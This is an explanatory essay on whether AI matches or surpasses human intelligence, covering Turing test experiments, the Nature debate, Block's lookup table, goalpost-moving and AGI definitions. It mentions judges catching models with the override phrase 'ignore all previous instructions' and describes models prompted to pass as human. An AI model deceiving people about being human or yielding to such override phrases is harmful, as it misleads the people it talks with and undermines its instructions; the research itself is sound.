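In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with the other participant and one with an AI system, and wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software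 delayed the AI system's replies according to their length so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which witness was the machine. After up to five minutes of conversation, the judge had to say which witness was human.

The researchers prompted all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told them that they were taking part in a Turing test. The prompt also included recent news and other facts that human participants would know. For some games the researchers added a persona, telling the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They then tested the best combinations of prompt and model in new games, which made it less likely that the results came from a lucky pick.

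The win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
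| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell the machine from the human would pick the machine as the human about half the time. But a rate near 50% can also mean that the judges weren't paying attention, or that there were too few games to reveal a difference. ELIZA was included to check for inattention, and the judges identified it as a machine most of the time. The number of games is a bigger concern for some results. With the persona, LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. Allowing for chance, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 55%, and at 36% the judges would be right nearly two times in three.

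GPT-4.5's result with the persona doesn't have this weakness, because judges in both groups picked it as the human, over the real person they were also talking to, clearly more than 50% of the time.

Strictly speaking, a machine that judges pick as the human in 73% of games isn't indistinguishable from a person. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of those games, so the conversations contained clues that the judges misread. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and reply that if two real people competed, one might also strike most judges as more human. That seems fair, but it means the contest measures how well each witness matches the judge's idea of a human.

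### What the judges went by

ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o in a three-party Turing test. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, while ELIZA could only rearrange the user's words, so a test of intelligence should have separated them easily. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports that many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Prolific participants chose ELIZA in 27% of its games, within three points of the rate Turing had forecast for the year 2000.

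The persona is also a problem for anyone who treats the win rate as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 was the same network with the same knowledge in both conditions, yet some advice about slang and shyness doubled its win rate. One could answer, in Firestone's terms, that GPT-4.5 already had the competence but didn't show it without the persona. Bergen gives a more precise explanation in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take.

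The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Not knowing something that any AI should know was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so the wrong sum given by Turing's imaginary machine would have helped it seem human.

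A machine could win through simple tricks alone, even though it must seem more human than about half of the people it competes against. If judges decide mainly on style, a machine with the right style can beat people who write stiffly. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone wouldn't be enough, but GPT-4.5 had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old and the human witnesses had not. The researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions.

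Passing still takes real ability, because the machine has to follow what a stranger says, avoid contradicting itself and answer unexpected questions without a script. ELIZA couldn't do this, and until a few years ago neither could any other program. The test doesn't show how far this ability extends beyond the conversation.

### Longer conversations and better judges

The usual complaint about the experiment is that five minutes is too short. Many games were even shorter, and the typical conversation had just eight messages. For the journal version, Jones and Bergen therefore ran another study with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes and the typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 89 of 150 games, or 59%. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%.

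The extra time helped people to catch ELIZA but not the language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant, and it can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's because both the model and the time limit were different. But the result counts against the idea that LLMs pass only because the judge runs out of time. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real group discussions from LLM-generated ones, also found no significant effect of length. Its participants were right 61% of the time.

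Jones and Bergen haven't tested expert judges. In their main experiment, people who said they knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But using chatbots often doesn't make someone a specialist who knows where these models fail and has practised catching them. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used a known trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. If the tricks caused the higher accuracy, experts would probably do much better than the undergraduates.

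Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor set a harder version of the Turing test in 2002, when they bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules give each judge two hours with every candidate. Small talk can run out in that time, and the judge can return to something said at the start or teach the candidate a new game.

### The case in Nature

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment that uses the Turing test as one piece of a larger argument. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is a linguist at UC San Diego and not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the experiments.)

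They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They take this to require breadth, meaning competence in many fields, and enough depth in each. They deny general intelligence to pocket calculators and chess programs, which have depth without breadth. Their case therefore doesn't depend on treating one superhuman feat as proof of other abilities.

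Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers adequate conversation, school exams and simple reasoning. The second, expert level, includes olympiad medals, doctoral problems in several subjects and fluency in dozens of languages. The third would require revolutionary discoveries and consistent superiority to the leading experts in many fields. They argue that LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that the third isn't necessary for human-level intelligence because we don't demand it of people.

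They also think we should judge machines as we judge one another. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer intelligence from what they say and how they solve problems. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. They write that LLMs already exceed the standard we set for people, since we credit individuals with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Much of the comment answers objections. It argues that LLMs could be intelligent without forming goals of their own, as an oracle that speaks only when consulted could be, and without having bodies, as a brain in a vat could be. LLMs also need far more examples than a child does, but the comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the two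 sides start from different definitions of intelligence.

In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but in their reply about bodies call it anthropocentric to require motor control. They could restrict the definition to tasks that a person can do by reading and writing, which would make their claim easier to defend but also narrower.

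### The replies

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wrote a short response in *Nature* with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that doing well on tests doesn't amount to general intelligence, which they say has always meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. Companies train models on material that resembles the tests, so scores can rise without the models becoming more dependable elsewhere. Marcus and his colleagues regard the Turing test as especially easy to game, and mention the chatbot Eugene Goostman.

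Goostman is a weak example against the *Nature* comment, since it failed to convince most of its judges and couldn't have passed a school exam. Chen and colleagues also don't rely on conversation alone. The warning about training is a stronger objection because it applies to expert-level evidence as well, and even many impressive scores are weak evidence if they are all inflated for the same reason.

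Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new, but nobody concludes that they could reason flexibly about people. In a closer example, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

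That fault matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement. But it is also a difference in behaviour, and a test that measured confidence as well as ratings would detect it, as this one did. So the example shows that Chen and colleagues need more thorough behavioural tests, not that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

Some of the reply is already out of date. It describes the models' mathematical results as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, and says that current systems struggle when faced with something new. Later in 2026, a model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. The reply also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benefit firms get from a technology depends on cost, law and habit as well as capability.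 The complaint about reliability has held up better. Models still make errors that a competent person wouldn't, and it is hard to predict where.

Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that we credit other people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do. But people built LLMs to predict text, and that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without assuming any understanding.

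But knowing how a network was trained isn't the same as knowing what it learned. We know that AlphaZero was trained to predict results and moves, yet researchers had to search its network to find the ideas behind its play. Similarly, "it predicts the next word" doesn't explain how a model predicts the next word of a correct proof that nobody has written before. If it did so by reasoning, Vannacci's mechanism and the model's intelligence would both be part of the explanation.

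Other philosophers object to the question itself. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, so the question in the comment's title can be answered yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike any person's, which makes a single scale of intelligence misleading. A machine is more likely to pass the Turing test if it hides these patterns.

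### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) makes the best-known philosophical argument against the test. He imagines a machine that could pass without being intelligent at all. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

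Block's machine would converse as well as the people who wrote its stored conversations, whatever the judge asked, so asking harder questions or more of them wouldn't expose it. But it only looks up replies in those conversations. Block concludes that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

Such a machine is impossible to build. Suppose that the judge never has more than 10,000 sensible messages to choose from, which is far too few. The table needs a reply for every sequence of messages that the judge could have sent, and for the nth turn that comes to

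10,000^n = 10^(4n)

replies. A typical conversation in the five-minute experiment had about four messages from the judge, so the last turn alone needs 10^16 replies. At 11 turns, typical of the 15-minute games, the number is 10^44. At 20 turns it is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine being practical. If intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly, then the lookup machine is intelligent by definition, which most people find absurd. Some philosophers resist this argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of something about its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. But anyone who shares Block's reaction to the machine has good reason to reject the behaviourist definition.

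The lookup-table argument weakens the test much less as evidence of intelligence. If a real system converses well, we can rule out a complete lookup table because no computer could hold one. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and even the table for a four-turn conversation would need about 25,000 replies for each of those numbers. So the model must be able to construct replies that nobody stored.

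The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, applies Block's argument to LLMs anyway. He says the lookup table establishes that something unintelligent could behave intelligently, and LLMs prove that such a thing needn't be larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show. We know the lookup machine is unintelligent because Block told us exactly how it works, but nobody can yet describe in similar detail how an LLM arrives at an answer.

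Maudlin's better point is that when a person talks sensibly, we also rightly take into account that they are human and grew up learning from experience. He compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if we know that someone has filled the shelves with imitations. LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human conversation, so sounding like a person is weaker evidence of other human abilities in them than it would be in a stranger, or in an alien that had never met us.

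A partial form of lookup is also quite possible. A model doesn't need to have stored every conversation if it was trained on thousands of accounts of falling in love and can adapt them. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways of catching a machine, probably because people have written so much about them. The more accurate judges typed things that hardly anyone would write. Both results would be expected if the models rely heavily on familiar material, but people also cope better with familiar topics than with nonsense. A transcript shows only the answers, so researchers have to compare them with the training data or study the network itself to find out how far the model is adapting existing text.

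## Are critics moving the goalposts?

In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues complain that each time LLMs succeed at something, sceptics predict they will fail at something slightly harder. If sceptics do this, nothing a machine did could change their minds, and their objections to chess and conversation as evidence would deserve much less weight.

The complaint that critics move the goalposts is much older than LLMs. It underlies the idea of the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as intelligence once machines can do it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb each success and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and engineers now treat both as routine. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying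 that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. He later wrote that he had been talking about intelligence, which people take to be whatever machines haven't done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

McCorduck was partly describing who gets the credit. A phone company can stop calling its speech recognition "AI" without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Tesler thought people withdraw the word "intelligence" once a machine succeeds, while Brooks thought they withdraw it once the success is explained. LLMs help distinguish these ideas because they succeed at many tasks, but nobody can yet explain in detail how. If Brooks was right, people should be slower to dismiss LLMs than they were to dismiss Deep Blue, whose designers could explain how it chose its moves. But a rough explanation may be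 enough. In a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci dismissed LLMs on the grounds that people built them to predict text.

### Testing the AI effect on readers

In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, that tested something close to the AI effect. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) traces the idea for the studies to AlphaGo's victories. Santoro and Monin noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do.

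The researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and doing computations. They considered the other ten distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. As expected, the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But people rated humans as more capable of all 20, even doing computations, which machines have done faster since the 1940s. Participants may have been thinking of understanding a sum rather than calculating it quickly.

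In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree readers did. Santoro and Monin ran further studies to check other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

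With about 400 people in each group, even a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant by the usual test.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential. Readers gave more weight to love and morality, but they didn't give less to the shared attributes. That part of the prediction is the closest to what Tesler described, so its failure weakens the case for citing the study as proof that critics move the goalposts.

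The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, which isn't the same as intelligence. Someone can think love matters more to being human than logic does and still call a logical machine intelligent. The study mainly compared two groups of readers, whereas the charge against critics is that the same people change their standard over the years. Santoro and Monin add in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known. Some attributes that seemed distinctive then, such as having a personality, may seem less so to people who now chat with LLMs every day.

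### What the public thinks

Polls show roughly how the public compares AI with people, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Given a margin of error of about four points, the public is evenly split.

Their answers varied with the kind of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. On questions that need creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse. Respondents also compared AI with named people. In that comparison, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said that it thinks better than Joe Biden, but many were probably expressing an opinion of the politician rather than judging AI.

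A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had used a stricter comparison. It asked 1,099 American adults how capable AI is now at various tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally". Each person saw a random 15 of the 22 tasks, including these:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% |
| Creating software | 34% | 20% | 24% |
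| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 17% | 39% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 20% | 51% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 12% | 58% |

YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, and no task had a majority who thought AI was better. People who thought AI was better outnumbered those who thought it was worse at only four tasks: translation, software, weather forecasts and personalised recommendations. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked the same question, 42% thought AI was better at translation and 29% at software. Those shares had changed little by the newer poll, despite fast progress in AI. People may have raised their standards as the models improved, or they may not have noticed the improvement, since 26% of respondents to the newer poll said they never use AI tools.

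YouGov also asks Americans twice a year which of several statements they agree with most. One option is "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans" (Our World in Data, *Robots smarter than humans now*, 2026). The answers are hard to interpret because people use the word "robots" for very different machines. In an undated British poll, YouGov found that 21% of people thought robots had already overtaken human intelligence and another 38% thought they would in time. But 61% of the respondents counted driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners as robots, and 22% counted machines like self-checkouts.

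The public may not treat intelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo in October 2025. In it, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents thought both were likely. They may believe that human intelligence includes something a machine could lack while still outwitting us. Or they may have agreed with each statement just because it sounded plausible, as people often do in surveys.

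### Two reasons to drop a test

People who stop treating chess as a sign of intelligence may be protecting their conviction that machines can't be intelligent, and so raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Or they may be correcting a mistake, because they believed that playing chess well required general intelligence and then saw a machine play well without it. As with Shannon's dilemma, they stop counting chess either way.

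A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second reason can be legitimate. Suppose that a machine with general intelligence would win at chess with probability 0.9, and that we think a narrow one would win with probability only 0.05. After a win, we update the odds that the machine is general:

new odds = old odds × P(win if general) / P(win if narrow)

The fraction is 0.9/0.05, or 18. If we first thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the machine was general, the odds were 1 to 9. The win makes them 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

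Now suppose we learn that narrow machines also win with probability 0.9. The fraction becomes 0.9/0.9, or 1, so a win leaves the chance that the machine is generally intelligent at 1 in 10. The standard for general intelligence hasn't changed, but we have learned that chess results aren't evidence of whether a machine meets it.

Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, writes that several tasks that once separated machines from people have lost their "discriminative power". The CAPTCHA, a picture of distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read, still worked when he wrote, but he expected programs to learn to read the letters too. It is fair for a website to switch to a different test once they do, because the purpose is still to find out whether the visitor is human.

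Critics who stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine succeeds at it need evidence that the machine is narrow. We can examine a chess engine and confirm that it does nothing but play chess. It would be circular to argue that winning doesn't take intelligence because a machine won and machines aren't intelligent. Someone who reasons like this will conclude that a machine's success at any task is no evidence of its intelligence.

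The formula also applies to failures. With the original numbers, a general machine loses with probability 0.1 and a narrow one with probability 0.95, so a loss divides the odds of generality by 9.5. If both kinds of machine win with probability 0.9, they also lose equally often, and a loss isn't evidence either way. So a critic who thinks that winning at chess is no evidence of general intelligence can't use the poor chess of LLMs as evidence that they lack it.

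Successes and failures don't have to count equally, though. Suppose a general machine would have a 0.3 probability of solving an open mathematical problem, and a narrow machine 0.01. A solution then multiplies the odds that the machine is general by 30, while a failure multiplies them by about 0.7. Enthusiasts can therefore reasonably give more weight to a success than to a failure on such a problem, as long as they don't ignore the failure.

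### Chess and conversation

Abandoning chess as a test of intelligence was mostly a correction. Hofstadter had written that chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue then played at champion level and could do nothing else. It is harder to judge critics who said nothing about chess until Deep Blue won and then said it had never mattered. They may have been right about chess, but they can't show that they would have said the same before the match.

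In Jones and Bergen's conversation experiment, judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of its games, while they would pick a program they couldn't distinguish from a person in about 50%. Fooling a single judge therefore multiplies the odds that a program converses like a person, rather than like ELIZA, by only 50/23, or about 2.2. GPT-4.5's record of 73% is much stronger evidence because it comes from many games, and nobody seriously thinks that GPT-4.5 converses like ELIZA.

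Critics suggest that a program could pass by talking like a person while having little other ability. They have some evidence for this, since judges mostly went by style and LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human conversation. But they can't point to a conversational equivalent of Stockfish, which plays chess and does nothing else. The programs that beat the human witnesses were all general-purpose LLMs that could also write code and answer exam questions. Nobody can therefore measure how often a fluent program with no other abilities would pass, and the case for dropping conversation as evidence is weaker than it was for chess.

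Searle published his argument against the Turing test in 1980 and Block published his in 1981, when no machine was close to passing, so neither was reacting to a machine's success. But someone who accepted the test until LLMs passed it, and only then objected that conversation is easy to fake, should be able to say what they learned about conversation that changed their mind.

People can also move the goalposts closer. The organisers who announced Eugene Goostman's success did this when they treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

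### Was generality the standard all along?

Marcus and his colleagues answer that they haven't moved the goalposts, because AGI has always meant reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. Earlier writing partly supports them. In 2011, Schaul and colleagues wrote that research on AGI is concerned with the range of environments in which a machine behaves intelligently, rather than how well it does in one of them. They proposed testing machines on many different games more than ten years before ChatGPT, and they were trying to build general machines rather than disparage existing ones. But they also listed arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as signs of intelligence that had "fallen into disuse" because machines now outperformed humans, which sounds like an admission of the AI effect.

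According to Schaul and colleagues, AI had this broad aim from the start, and many researchers later specialised in narrower problems because these were more manageable. But "always" is too strong, given what Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed in 1958 for a successful chess machine. Researchers can have a broad aim and still believe that success at one well-chosen task would show that a machine had achieved it. Those who believed this about chess had to revise their standard of evidence, even if their goal stayed the same.

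Chen and colleagues also accept generality as the standard. The two sides disagree more about what counts as evidence of generality, especially about which tasks are unfamiliar. Once a task has been published, companies can train models on similar ones, so a critic can always say that the task was familiar and that the real test is the next unfamiliar one. Sometimes this is true. There are signs, for example, that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC puzzles. But if a critic never says which tasks would be unfamiliar enough, the prediction that machines will fail at them can't be proved wrong.

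### Saying in advance what would count

Critics can protect themselves against the charge of moving the goalposts by writing down a task and its conditions before any machine succeeds at it. They should also say what they would conclude from a success. If they think a narrow system might well succeed, they need to say that beforehand too, because saying so afterwards will look like an excuse.

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil put the rules in writing when Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor therefore can't ask for more than the agreed two hours if a machine passes, and Kurzweil can't claim to have won based on results from five-minute tests. But the bet would settle only whether a machine can pass, and people could still argue about what passing proves.

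Gary Marcus, whom people often accuse of moving the goalposts, has also made specific predictions. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the following five tasks by 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- do the same with a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
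- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet, but Marcus had published a list of tasks that could prove him wrong. Even predictions made in advance don't remove every disagreement. One of the tasks is cooking, which requires a body, and Chen and colleagues don't think intelligence requires one. A machine without a body could still meet Marcus's standard by succeeding at three of the other tasks.

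François Chollet's ARC tests are a harder case because he and his colleagues have replaced them with more difficult versions as models improved, which looks like moving the goalposts. In December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on the original puzzles, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule allows the tests to change while the standard stays the same, and Chollet would have to concede that AGI had arrived if designers kept trying to find such tasks and failed.

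The rule is flawed because it doesn't say how hard the designers have to look. Nobody noticed KataGo's weakness with rings for years, until researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses. A similar search might turn up an easy task that a machine fails even if it does almost everything else better than people. Under Chollet's rule, that machine would not be an AGI until its makers had fixed every such weakness anyone could find.

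## Which definitions of surpassing human intelligence have been met?

Chollet's rule is one of many proposed standards for AGI or superintelligence. Machines met the most lenient ones decades ago, but nothing built so far comes close to meeting the strictest. Several require only that a machine match people, but they are relevant here because a machine that can't match people hasn't surpassed them.

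### Superiority at one task

The least demanding standard is superhuman performance at a single task. Calculators meet it in arithmetic and Stockfish meets it in chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also counts programs for Go and shogi, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. Many of these programs work very differently from people, but they meet this standard because it considers only results.

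*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that grades a system on how well it performs and, separately, on whether it is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not graded | calculator software | online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | about the level of an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
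| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none |

Morris and colleagues place Stockfish and AlphaZero at the highest level for narrow systems and Deep Blue one level lower, although it beat the world champion. They call their placements approximate and don't explain why Deep Blue is lower, but the reason may be how close the 1997 match was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written by researchers at the same company, calls Deep Blue superhuman.

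A calculator does sums better than anyone alive, so its performance should put it at Level 5, yet the table by Morris and colleagues lists it as something that isn't AI. They also say that a definition of AGI should consider what a system can do and ignore how it does it. By that principle, a calculator and a chess engine differ only in which task they do well. The table therefore seems to rest on an earlier judgement that chess takes intelligence and arithmetic doesn't.

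### Human level at most tasks

Machines can easily meet a standard of breadth if it requires little skill. In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that existing language models were already artificial general intelligences because they could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but reply that a model also has to be reliably correct.

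"Levels of AGI" defines Level 2 for general systems, "Competent AGI", as performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning new skills. This level is probably the closest to what most researchers mean by AGI. "Levels of AGI" rated no public system as having reached it as of September 2023.

Probably no human being meets the standard for Competent AGI, because each task is judged against people who have the relevant skill. If the list includes many specialist tasks, the machine has to do most of them about as well as a typical specialist, for example translating Japanese like a typical translator and reading X-rays like a typical radiologist. An educated person can do this in a few specialities. A Competent AGI would therefore surpass every individual in breadth, even if the best specialists could beat it at each task.

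Researchers disagree about whether the latest models qualify. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) adopt roughly the same threshold and write that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They reach this judgment despite mentioning the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in one batch. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), though he was speaking before GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's other advances. The comment in *Nature* a month later argued that language models already have human-level intelligence.

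No agreed test can settle this. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a machine should be tested on and what share it has to pass, except that the share should be very high and probably below 100%. They also say that a machine isn't an AGI if people can find tasks that humans can typically do and it can't. These rules can conflict. Suppose a model loses track of the pieces halfway through a game of chess, which most people who know how to play can avoid. Under the percentage rule it has failed one task on a long list, but the other rule may disqualify it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later DeepMind framework, says that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

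Morris and colleagues also reject the Turing test as a measure of AGI because modern LLMs pass some versions of it. They had separate evidence that the models of 2023 were weak at most tasks, including mathematics. Without that evidence, their argument would be circular, because it would assume that any test LLMs can pass is too easy.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that *Levels of AGI* lacks. It defines an AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list has ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a machine needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

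| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition gives no extra credit for superhuman performance. The mathematics tests stop at calculus, so a model that proves a new theorem gets the same 10 points as one that can only pass the tests. Stockfish would score about zero, because none of the tasks is chess. A calculator might earn a point or two for arithmetic, but it would do poorly even there because some of the problems are written in words.

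When Noah Smith counts memory among the advantages of computers, he means how much a model can recall from its training. That is closer to general knowledge, where GPT-5 scored 9, than to storing memories, where it scored zero. The memory tests measure whether a system can keep something new, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. GPT-5 couldn't do this, so although it knew far more than any well-educated adult, it was much worse at adding to what it knew.

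Equal weights count reaction speed as much as reasoning, and someone could reasonably object to that. Leaving out sight, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 63% (44 points out of 70). But no weighting that includes memory could make GPT-5 an AGI.

A stronger objection is that some well-educated adults would fail too. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Full marks are therefore better treated as a sign that a machine has all the usual human abilities than as a requirement for general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that the models tested in 2025 fail, because the standard demands parity in every domain, but points out that the definition doesn't say whether a system may wait to be prompted.

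GPT-5's score of 57% is more than a year old and can't be used as a score for GPT-6 Astra. A newer system might earn points for memory by saving notes between conversations, and judges would then have to decide whether the notes count as the model's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might well not count them, because they want to test the underlying abilities rather than tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing one.

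Gary Marcus, one of the paper's 33 authors, has now put his name to a list of abilities and a pass mark, whatever he has said about earlier milestones.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". If this work includes cooking, nursing and building, current systems clearly fall short. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research in 2021. If only work at a computer counts, good mathematics scores are not enough to show that the definition has been met. That would require comparing machines with people job by job, including how much supervision the machines need.

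### Ultraintelligence and superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good set a much higher standard in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

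Good's definition is impossible to meet if read literally. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both sides play well, so no machine can far surpass a careful adult at it. Good presumably had in mind activities with more room for improvement, but no current machine meets the definition even when it is limited to those. Smith, who thinks that superintelligence is already here, concedes that people are still better at some things.

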